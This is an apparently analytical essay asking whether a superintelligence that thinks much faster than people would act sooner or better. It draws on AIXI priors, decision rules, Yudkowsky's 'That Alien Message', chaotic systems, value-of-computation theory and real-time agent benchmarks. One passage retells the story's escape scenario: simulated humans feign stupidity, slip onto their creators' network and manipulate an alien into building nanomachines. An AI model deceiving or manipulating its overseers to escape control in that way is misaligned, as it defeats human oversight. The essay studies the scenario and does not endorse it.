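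While the agent obeys the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so its credence in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that is about 99%. Deviating can then be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as the policy's ordinary expected reward stays above 0.01. Although its reasoning is perfect, it never tries the one action that would show it was wrong.

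Leike and Hutter's other results are similar. If AIXI maximizes reward over only a finite period, there is a prior under which every policy is optimal. One proposed measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all environments, weighted by a prior, and under some priors doing nothing scores close to the maximum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any rival one can construct an environment in which the policy earns more reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a result that bears on speed. Under what it calls the Gödel prior, AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limited computation, never takes any action.

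Leike and Hutter say that these priors, which were built to cause trouble, should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. They considered requiring that the machine behind the prior be able to imitate a standard machine with only a short extra program. This would not rule out the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, which needs only seven extra bits, and somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. One exception they describe is a class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In these environments, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead ends up acting optimally.

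The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. According to Leike and Hutter, the agent BayesExp converges on good behaviour in a weak sense, but it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet that weak standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does has any effect. An agent in charge of a town's water supply would have to explore by treating the water based on a guess.

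For most everyday questions, a superintelligence would have so much evidence that a sensible prior and a slightly odd one would lead to the same action. The prior matters most when the superintelligence has little relevant evidence and experimenting would be too risky or slow. These are also the cases where people most want to know what it would do.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

A mind that distrusts its prior could use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Sometimes a range is enough to choose an action. If the probability of X is between 30% and 70%, the mind should still shut off the supply, because treating for X is better only above 80%. But if the range is 70% to 95%, treating for X is worth 10 at the low end and 85 at the high end, while shutting off the supply is worth 40 throughout, so expected utility no longer determines which action is best.

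Two well-known rules don't need a single probability. Under maximin, the agent looks at the worst result each action could have and chooses the action whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, it first works out how much each action would fall short of the best available action in each case, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original water example, both lead to the same choice as expected utility:

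| Action | Worst outcome | Regret if X | Regret if Y | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for X | −200 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Treat for Y | −200 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Shut off the supply | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Maximin and minimax regret lead to different actions when the mind applies them to the expected utilities across the range from 70% to 95%. Under maximin the mind shuts off the supply, because treating for X could be worth as little as 10. Under minimax regret it treats for X, because treating is at most 30 worse than shutting off (at 70%), while shutting off could be 45 worse than treating (at 95%). The mind could not work out which rule to use by thinking more, unless it found a reason to prefer one kind of caution to the other.

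The standard objection to maximin is that it ranks actions by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a fire breaks out while the hydrants are dry, and that this outcome is worth −300. The expected utility of shutting off the supply barely changes, from 40 to 39.9997. But −300 is worse than −200, so under maximin the mind should now treat the water on a guess. Worst-case reasoning makes more sense against an opponent. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the maximin rule for an environment whose goals are exactly opposed to the agent's. Ordinary pollution involves no such opponent, but the mind would be right to expect the worst if a saboteur could see its plan before choosing the contaminant.

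Minimax regret has a different defect. Adding an option that nobody would take can change which of the other options ranks best. Suppose the mind learns of an experimental additive that is worth 400 if the contaminant is X and −1,000 if it is Y. The additive's expected utility is −300, and none of the three rules recommends it. But it raises the best possible result against X from 100 to 400. The largest regret from shutting off the supply is now 360, while the largest regret from treating for X is still 300. Under minimax regret, the mind should therefore treat for X, which has an expected utility of −50.

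Both rules also ignore good evidence when applied directly to the outcomes. If a laboratory result raised the mind's credence in X to 99%, treating for X would have an expected utility of 97. The mind would still shut off the supply under either rule, because Y would still be possible. The rules are therefore more plausible as fallbacks when probabilities are doubtful than as replacements for probability.

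### Optimal for whom

As with the umbrella, changing only the utilities can change the best choice. Suppose the town has a large dialysis unit that can't run without mains water, so shutting off the supply is worth −100 instead of 40. X and Y are still equally likely, but treating on a guess (−50) is now the best choice. Ortega and colleagues point out that "optimal" always means optimal relative to some objective, and that for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy maximises.

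The arithmetic also doesn't by itself make a mind care about the town. A mind that wanted only to keep its pumps running would put different numbers in the table and could act on them just as quickly and with just as much thought.

Unlimited thinking doesn't lead every mind to the same optimal action, because an action is optimal only given some evidence, a prior and a goal. Two minds with unlimited time to think could differ on any of these and rightly do different things with the same water supply. Even if they shared a prior and a goal, thinking could help them treat the water with confidence only if the evidence they already had pointed to X or to Y and they hadn't yet worked out which.

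## What thinking alone can settle

According to premise 3 of the argument from speed, the mind already has the evidence it needs, or soon will. That can be true even when nobody knows the answer yet, because people often miss what their own evidence implies. A fast mind would miss much less. How much this helps depends on how much of its uncertainty is computational rather than empirical.

### A safe with a forty-digit combination

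A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. How much should someone pay for the first 20 digits?

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, point out that the digits are worth nothing under the standard calculation. In that calculation, information has value only if it changes the probabilities of the events that matter, and after hearing the digits the buyer still gives each secret number a probability of 1 in 1,000. Yet people would gladly pay for the digits, because they cut the possible combinations to about a million. Halpern and colleagues also discuss the safe in their paper on the prime-number bet, and compare buying the digits to buying a book on speed-reading.

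The price makes sense if the agent is choosing between algorithms, as it was with the prime number. Here an algorithm is a list of combinations to try and a rule for when to stop. Suppose the agent has time for 2²⁰ (about a million) tries. Without the digits, its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the best algorithm is worth about 95 cents. With the digits, the agent is certain to open the safe, so they are worth almost the whole prize.

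Whether a fast mind could open the safe by thinking depends on the lock. If the mind has to turn a dial, every try is a small experiment. At one try per second, the full set of combinations would take about 35,000 years and the reduced set 12 days, however fast the mind thinks. But suppose the number on the door is the product of two large primes, and the combination is those primes written out. All the necessary information is then on the door, and a fast enough mind would open the safe at the first try, though a person might never work out the combination. Halpern and Pass describe a similar case, in which an informant sends an agent a product of two large primes and reveals a secret only if the agent can factor it.

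In an intermediate case, the mind would have a copy of the lock's software and could try combinations on it. Thinking a million times faster would then help about as much as knowing 20 of the binary digits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Adding 20 digits to the lock would cancel the advantage.

These cases suggest asking whether unlimited computation on the evidence the agent already has would change its probabilities. If it would, at least some of the agent's uncertainty is computational. If not, the uncertainty is empirical, as with the two contaminants in the water supply, and the agent will have to get new evidence or act without it.

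Most practical questions have some parts that thinking can settle and others that require new information. Suppose someone sequences the fungus in the wheat valley and sends the mind its genome. The mind could in principle use the genome and known chemistry to work out whether an existing fungicide would bind to the fungus's proteins, but they wouldn't show whether spores have already reached the next valley.

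### Four million bits from the stars

People who defend premise 3 usually argue that far more questions are computational than we tend to think. Yudkowsky makes this case in his short story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are timed to reach Earth at regular intervals, and most people take them for a message in binary.

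The pattern in the stars' flickering is too repetitive to be a compressed message. It divides into groups of 32 bits and roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The horizontal and vertical patterns differ in a way that an ordinary picture's wouldn't, which counts against the obvious guess that the grid is a flat picture. The stars stop flickering after a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits.

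After years of work, researchers have two main theories: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Researchers guard against theories that merely fit the data by showing brilliant students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

Ten years later, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. Physicists then work out laws of motion for the objects. A third grid, after another ten years, forces a major revision, but the fourth adds little, and the next three look much as expected.

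The grids are frames of a film. The senders are aliens who are not very intelligent, and the Earth is almost certainly a simulation on a computer in their universe. After a million years they explain how to signal back. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, solve the local equivalent of protein folding and persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the mail. The vials produce nanomachines, which finally let the humans act "at a reasonable speed".

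This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. If the aliens' days are as long as ours, the humans are about 60 billion times faster, which is 6,000 times the ten-million-fold ratio between the speeds of transistors and neurons. A new grid arrives every five milliseconds of alien time.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what his evidence could have told him. He accepts that there is a limit. Each additional bit, he writes, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, and that the hypotheses predicting yes have a total probability of q. A yes eliminates 1 − q of the probability and a no eliminates q, so the expected amount eliminated is

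q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The expected amount of probability eliminated is largest when q is one half, where it equals one half. A more surprising answer would eliminate more, but it is also less likely. If q is 1%, a yes would eliminate 99% of the probability, but the expected amount is only about 2%.

This limit is generous, since forty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a trillion, and a single photograph can contain millions of bits. Yudkowsky also accepts that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. The second of these limits matters most for the wheat. The dozen photographs may contain more than enough bits to identify a fungus, but they can't help determine whether spores have reached the next valley if none of those bits correlates with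 it.

The story is limited as evidence for premise 3 because its author decided what the message would reveal. Even so, the civilisation needs new evidence. The best minds on the planet work for years without ruling out either theory, and then about two minutes of new data are enough to favour one.

The humans also spend most of the story waiting. They wait ten years for each new frame, and a million years, or about nine minutes of alien time, before they can reply. They decide not to probe their simulation for bugs in case doing so shuts them down. The escape would look extremely fast to the aliens, but the humans achieve it by putting off almost every action until they have the means or the information to take it safely.

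### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky also claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. The theory might not rank above Newton's, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Yudkowsky adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

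The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a long reply to this paragraph. titotal takes the claim to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames of the apple, and general relativity a fairly high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal grants that the first images would be very informative. From two or three frames, a superintelligence might infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. But the amount learned from each new frame falls quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

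The main objection is that the force is too weak to see. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre. The distance in titotal's post is about ten times smaller because of an error in the acceleration, but the conclusion is the same. Henry Cavendish measured such a force two centuries ago, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

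The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. If anything, titotal argues, that looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. Other explanations don't need such an object. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Even if masses do attract, a webcam can't show how the force changes with distance.

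General relativity is even harder to detect. Astronomers found support for it in a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and in the bending of starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the sun. Neither effect would show up in a video of an apple. titotal also reveals that both pictures in the post are computer graphics, made without Newton's or Einstein's laws in the code, so a superintelligence that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

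Readers of the post had several replies:

- General relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory. It looks that way to people who learn flat geometry first, but a superintelligence might be equally at home with curved spaces.
- The basic laws of physics might take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. (Another reader answered that most of the work lies elsewhere. The superintelligence would also have to infer that there is a camera, and a planet, and that the planet has apples on it.)
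- A real photograph contains more than the apple's motion. Its shadows, reflections and water droplets show how light behaves, and people arrived at relativity partly by studying light.
- The existence of apples, cameras and a mind to look at them is itself evidence, because most possible laws of physics would presumably produce none of these.

One of the more sympathetic readers declined to defend the three-frame claim at all, on the grounds that nothing important depended on it.

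Distinguishing between considering a hypothesis and knowing that it is true resolves part of the dispute. Considering a hypothesis takes very little evidence. Mathematicians developed curved geometry before Einstein used it, and a mind with enough subjective time could list every reasonably short theory of gravity before seeing an apple fall. This is computation, which a fast mind would be very good at. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is only that general relativity would be on the list, and titotal's objections don't refute that.

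To know which theory is true, the mind needs evidence that the theories predict differently. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)

For an apple near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. The fraction on the right is therefore almost exactly 1. A mind that starts with odds of 1 to 99 against Einstein will finish with the same odds, however long it studies the frames. It could use that time to work out which observation would tell the theories apart, but someone would still have to make that observation, for example by looking at Mercury through a telescope.

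Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* rightly warns against a different mistake, assuming that a discovery needed all the experiments that led to it. It imagines another Earth where people patch Newton's theory with one correction after another and discover general relativity only at the end. They then insist that not even a perfect Bayesian could have found it from Mercury's orbit alone, because so many makeshift theories would have fitted. But Einstein didn't find it by thought alone either. He spent over a year on a mistaken version of his theory, and one reason he abandoned it was that it gave the wrong answer for Mercury. He had narrowed an enormous range of theories to a few by thinking, and an old observation helped him choose between them.

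### Twelve bounces

In the cases so far, the mind could in principle collect the missing evidence beforehand. For some questions about the future, though, collecting more evidence now hardly helps.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers three round disks near the top of a frictionless table. The player's aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance when it reaches a disk of radius R. It then hits a slightly different point on the curved edge and leaves at a slightly different angle. By the time it has travelled a distance L to the next disk, its error is at least 2L/R times as large as before. With disks of radius 2 centimetres placed 5 centimetres apart, that is a factor of five per bounce. After N bounces,

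error ≥ 5ᴺ × initial error

An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk might miss it.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times better but adds fewer than nine bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error by about five, and nine bounces multiply it by almost two million. In general, the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

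Heninger treats atomic precision as a hard limit and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that principle allows much finer precision for an object as heavy as a pinball. The limit for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. In practice, the jiggling atoms in the ball and disks would spoil the prediction long before that limit mattered. But even if Heninger's limit is ten million times too strict, correcting it extends the prediction by only about ten bounces.

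Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the place. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of everything. A real mind would know these only approximately, and in a chaotic system approximate knowledge soon becomes useless.

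Thinking can still help when a specific outcome can't be predicted. A mind that can't predict whether it will rain in a valley on a particular day next month can still estimate how often it rains there at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably.

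By the test from the safe example, uncertainty about the thirteenth bounce is empirical. The geometry is easy, and unlimited computation on the best available measurement would leave the ball's position just as uncertain. But the missing evidence becomes available as the ball moves. After eight bounces, anyone with a good camera can predict the next few. A player who can nudge the table during play can use all of this information, unlike one who has to commit to everything at launch. If a bounce takes a twentieth of a second, a mind with a speed factor of a million has the equivalent of about 14 hours to plan each nudge. Control can sometimes replace prediction altogether. A double pendulum swings chaotically on its own, but fast vibration at its pivot can hold it upright.

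### Planning years ahead

If chaos is common in human affairs, superior intelligence may matter less for long-range plans than for short ones, as Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. In their view, better models and more computing power improve predictions only up to some point in the future, beyond which even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers to compete successfully with one run entirely by AI, because a chief executive's decisions take years to show results, while an engineer's work can be judged as soon as it is finished.

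Barak and Edelman cite army test scores for Swedish men as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a large company depended mainly on the ability to process information, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

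These figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. A test for army recruits may not measure what makes a good executive, and boards also choose people for their contacts, confidence and experience. The figures also cover only the narrow range of human ability. They can't show what happens far outside it, or how much an executive would gain from having a thousand years to consider each decision.

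A critic of the essay also objects to its use of chaos theory. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does, eventually loses all trace of where it started. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling into a fixed pattern, so an early advantage in either can last and compound. A defender of the essay answers that the future of such a system combines a trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as a complicated one, with noise, which nobody can predict.

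The critic replies that fast processes take place inside slower ones, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back. In the wheat valley, nobody can forecast the weather on a harvest day ten years from now, but the mind can start breeding resistant wheat today because it will be useful in almost any weather. This reply seems right to me for many plans, but in making it the critic concedes that detailed plans with many dependent steps do badly over long periods, which was a large part of Barak and Edelman's point.

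The argument from chaos can also be taken too far, since people build dams and run countries in the same chaotic world. Chaos would make a superintelligence no better than us at planning only if we had already found nearly all of the world's predictable structure, and nobody has shown that we have.

Heninger's own example supports another reply, that a capable agent would choose plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. Good pinball players, as Heninger describes them, stay away from the chaotic part of the table instead of trying to calculate twelve bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Premise 3 needs much less evidence for such a plan, because the mind has to know only the facts on which the plan depends.

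But a plan like that isn't always available, and it can be more wasteful than one based on a good forecast. Suppose the wind will carry spores out of the valley in three weeks, and nobody can forecast its direction that far ahead. Clearing a strip of wheat on every side would work whichever way the wind blew, but would destroy perhaps four times as much of the crop as clearing only the downwind side. In two weeks the forecast will be good enough to show which side is downwind, and no amount of thinking today will make that forecast available sooner.

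## When to stop thinking

Premise 2 of the argument from speed is that more thinking finds better actions. This is often true, but an agent also has to judge when a better action is no longer worth the wait. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a chess player in a tournament who has looked at several lines and thinks moving her c-pawn is probably best. She could play the move now. She could also check it further, compare it with a bishop move, or look for moves she hasn't considered, but all of these use time on her clock.

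### What one more thought is worth

Sezener traces the theory of such choices to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. They treated a computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of computation = E[U(a′)] − E[U(a)] − C

Here a is the action that looks best now, E[U(a)] is its expected utility, and a′ is the action that will look best after the computation. The agent can't yet know which action a′ will be, so it averages over the results the computation might give. C is the utility lost to the time the computation takes. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a value above zero, and then act.

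Suppose the mind in charge of the wheat has the genome of the fungus and a choice of two fungicides. The first is worth 60. The second is worth 100 if it binds to the fungus's proteins and 10 if it doesn't, and the mind's credence that it binds is 40%. The second is therefore worth 46 on average, so the first looks better. The mind could run a simulation to find out whether the second binds, then switch to it if it does. This would raise the mind's expected utility from 60 to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, before counting the delay. If the delay lowers utility by 6, the net gain is 10 and the mind should run the simulation. If the first fungicide were worth more than 100, no result could change the choice, and the simulation would only delay treatment.

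This rule can stop too early if the agent judges computations one at a time. Suppose instead that the second fungicide is worth 100 if it both binds and survives rain, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and checking each takes a simulation that reduces the payoff by 3. After one good result, the second fungicide would be worth 50, which is still less than 60. Neither simulation can change the choice by itself, so each has a value of −3 and the agent stops. But if the agent ran the first simulation, and ran the second only after a good result, its net gain would average 5.5.

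Sezener criticizes earlier work for valuing each computation without considering the ones that might follow. Speed doesn't correct this mistake. With a millionfold speedup, the penalty for each simulation would be 0.000003, and a mind that judged the two simulations separately would still run neither.

### What speed changes

If each minute of delay loses 1 unit of value, ten hours of thinking at human speed loses 600 units. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the same thinking in 36 milliseconds and loses only 0.0006 units. Many computations that a person would be right to skip are therefore worthwhile for the faster mind.

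How thinking speed affects when to stop depends on how quickly the benefits of thinking fade. Suppose the best available plan is worth 1,000 more than the agent's first idea, and each subjective hour of thinking closes half the remaining gap. The agent should stop when it would gain less from improving the plan for another moment than it would lose from the delay.

| | Human speed | A million times faster |
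|---|---|---|
| Subjective time spent thinking | 3.5 hours | 23.5 hours |
| External time spent thinking | 3.5 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| Cost of the delay | 212 | 0.0014 |
| Improvement not found | 87 | 0.0001 |

The fast mind thinks for longer than a person in subjective time but still acts much sooner. This is the soundest part of the argument from speed. It assumes only that further thinking eventually stops helping, and the mind doesn't have to be any cleverer than a person.

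When thinking takes little effort, some errors also become less likely. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that must spend a little effort on each piece of evidence it reads. At some point the next piece won't be worth the effort, so the agent rationally stops. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then reach opposite conclusions when given the same evidence in the same order, because one finds the early evidence sufficient and never reads the rest. A speed superintelligence would have little reason to stop before reading all the evidence.

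### Four more moves

For some problems, more thinking always helps, but by gradually smaller amounts. A program that searches by brute force tries every possible sequence of actions. With 35 options at each step, roughly the number in a typical chess position, every further step multiplies the work by 35. Four steps multiply it by 1.5 million, so a millionfold speed-up lets the program search just under four steps further ahead in the same time. Another thousandfold speed-up would add about two more.

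Suppose that a plan gains 100 in value each time the search grows by a factor of 35, with smooth gains in between, and that delay still costs 1 per minute. If the agent has a speed factor of k and searches for t minutes, the value of its plan is

100 × log₃₅(kt) = 100 × log₃₅ k + 100 × log₃₅ t

plus a constant. The speed factor appears only in the first term on the right, so it has no effect on the best time to stop, which is after about 28 minutes. A mind that thinks a million times faster should also stop after 28 minutes, by which time it has thought for 53 years. It ends up with a much better plan but acts no sooner, much as airbags still fire at about the same point in a crash.

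If more thinking keeps helping, a fast mind has a reason to keep thinking, so premise 2 can be true in a way that undermines the conclusion that a fast mind acts soon. In practice, the gains from looking further ahead probably shrink, because distant steps depend more on guesses about how the world will respond. For the wheat, those gains may run out within seconds, once the mind has learned all it can from the photographs.

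With better methods, a millionfold speed-up can add more than four steps of lookahead. Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips a line of play once it is clear that a sensible opponent would never allow it. At its best, this reduces the effective number of options from 35 to about six, so the same speed-up adds nearly eight steps. Other programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out random continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Sezener built a version that chooses its simulations by their value of computation. With the same number of simulations, it found better actions than most rival methods. A fast mind would also have plenty of time to look for better methods.

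### Deciding how long to decide

An agent often doesn't know how much time it will have. It can use an interruptible or "anytime" algorithm, which has an answer ready early and improves it as time passes. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move it has found when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian trace the idea to work on AI in the late 1980s. A fast mind using such an algorithm would have a well-considered answer almost at once.

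To use such algorithms well, an agent has to know how quickly each one improves its answer. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and has to plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It already has a default route for each city, and more computing saves more money. With five hours, the company does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. If it had six hours, it should instead spend them all on the third city, which would save 4.

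If every hour spent on a city saved less than the one before, the company could give each hour to whichever city would gain most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm observe that returns to thinking tend to diminish, but usually not at every stage. An algorithm may need time to set up before it improves anything, or may get stuck and then start improving again after switching to another method. They prove that with such irregular returns, dividing up the time is NP-complete, even if the company can predict the savings perfectly. This means that nobody knows an efficient method for every large case. Their proof doesn't rule out methods that work well when the numbers involved are small.

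Working out how long to think also takes time. An agent could first consider whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether considering it is worthwhile, and so on without end. Sezener cites a proof that for a general class of problems, finding the best way to think about a problem is harder than solving it. An agent that tried to manage its thinking perfectly might therefore do worse than one that didn't manage it at all. Sezener expects an agent that manages its thinking a little to do better than either.

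A fast mind could work through the first few levels of this regress in little time. If each level took a thousand times longer than the one below, a mind that thought a million times faster than a person could finish the lowest level and the two above it in about the time a person needs for the lowest alone. It would then have to trust a rule it hadn't checked.

Designers usually end the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as a fixed limit on how far to look ahead or a quick estimate of the value of the next computation alone, despite the flaw in judging computations separately. Russell and Wefald developed a way to do part of the work in advance so that the agent can make these estimates quickly. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the whole program instead of each decision. People use simple rules too. Halpern and Pass describe a finding that older Harvard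 professors, who already had a health plan, chose newly offered options much less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan can reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the trouble.

### AI agents against the clock

Several recent experiments test how well AI agents handle this trade-off. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses three simple video games that keep running while the model thinks. The player crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks soup with a partner. If the model hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default move. The experiment measures time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model writes one after another.

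DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 0.92 out of 1 when it could write 32,000 tokens per step of the game, but only 0.05 when it could write 4,000. In one game, it steered the snake into a wall because it was following a plan for a position that no longer existed. DeepSeek's V3, which answers briefly, kept up with the games at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as they became harder. The best results under pressure came from running both models at once, with V3 reading R1's unfinished reasoning. The pair scored 0.58 at the fastest setting and 0.50 on the hardest games.

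These results also show that a model can gain a lot from speed alone. Going from 4,000 tokens per step to 32,000 has the same effect as running R1 eight times faster in an unchanged game. R1's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.92, though its reasoning would be no better. V3 already answers in time, so it would gain almost nothing.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, found the same pattern in more practical tasks. In one of them, a system has to pause a call recorder whenever a customer reads out card details. The application keeps using the latest answer until a new one arrives, so a late answer leaves the wrong decision in force. If the right decision changes ten times in two minutes and every answer comes three seconds late, even a perfect model is wrong for 30 of the 120 seconds. Lin and Wang scored each system by the share of time for which its current decision was correct,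 averaged over a range of speeds:

| System | Accuracy ignoring delay | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, low reasoning effort | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra, low reasoning effort | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Jev, a fast decision model | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Counting delay completely reverses the order. The best combination Lin and Wang tested, a fast model with Astra correcting it, was right 69.5% of the time. But with no delay, the two columns would be the same. Making all four systems a million times faster would roughly double Astra's score but add only about four points to Jev's. This is good evidence for premise 2 where premise 3 also holds, because Lin and Wang wrote the rules and all the relevant evidence into every question, so the model never had to find out more.

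Extra speed can also be useless. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 play the fighting game *Street Fighter* and trade in a simulated stock market. They varied the models' speed by changing their size and numerical precision, not how long they reasoned. The fighting game accepts only about five actions per second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit. The best player took 195 milliseconds, and a smaller model that took 142 did much worse. In the trading simulation, a mid-sized model that took 619 milliseconds to respond lost 3.3% in a day, while a faster version that took 394 lost 12.9%. Kang and colleagues suggest that acting faster on poor decisions can increase losses. But they used only one day of data for two companies, and the faster version ran at lower precision, which may have made its decisions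 worse.

An agent can also learn through training when to stop thinking, without calculating the value of each thought. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play *Frogger* and *Snake*. One version learned in games that paused while it reasoned. Another learned in games that kept moving, saw each new position while it was still reasoning, and faced gradually tighter time limits. When the time available per step fell from 400 tokens to 50, the first version lost at least 97% of its reward, while the second lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a new one. Even at 50 tokens per step, the second version did at least as well as one that never reasoned.

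### Thinking instead of looking

If a superintelligence thought a million times faster than a person, it could easily keep up with any of these games. But it could still make the mistake of relying on its own reasoning when it should check the world.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this mistake in 19 models that tried to fix real software problems. The software waited for the models, so the time spent thinking did no harm in itself. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning without seeking or using feedback. Some models kept planning and did little, some issued several commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and some gave up because they had predicted failure. Another AI model scored about 4,000 attempts from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether each had succeeded. Models with higher scores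 solved fewer problems. That correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since a weak model might both overthink and fail for other reasons.

OpenAI's o1 did better when it thought for longer. It solved 29.1% of the problems at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort. At high effort, giving it a built-in way to call software tools raised its success rate to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score from 2.4 to about 1.

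None of this shows that a superintelligence would overthink, since it might judge the limits of its own reasoning far better than o1, a model from 2024, could. But speed alone wouldn't correct the mistake, because a faster o1 that predicted the result of a test instead of running it would be wrong just as often.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared using extra computation for thinking with using it for acting. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B tasks on copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. When the model marked a task as finished, they told it to think again and let it carry on using the site. This raised its success rate from just under 24% to at least 28%. Spending the same amount of computation on longer reasoning before each step, or on choosing among several proposed steps, gained less than three percentage points. Shen and colleagues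 explain that longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". There were only 62 tasks, so the methods differed by just a few successes.

Their larger experiment used 427 tasks on live websites. Training the model with a gradually increasing limit on the number of steps raised its success rate from 55.8% to 64.8%. Allowing 30 steps from the start of training lowered it to 45.2%, because the model began clicking aimlessly. As its limit rose, the successful version ran more searches, went back to earlier pages more often, and wrote less reasoning before each step.

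## When to find out more before acting

An agent that stops reasoning to observe the world again must spend time, and perhaps money or goodwill, so it needs a way to judge beforehand whether the observation will be worth it.

### What a test is worth

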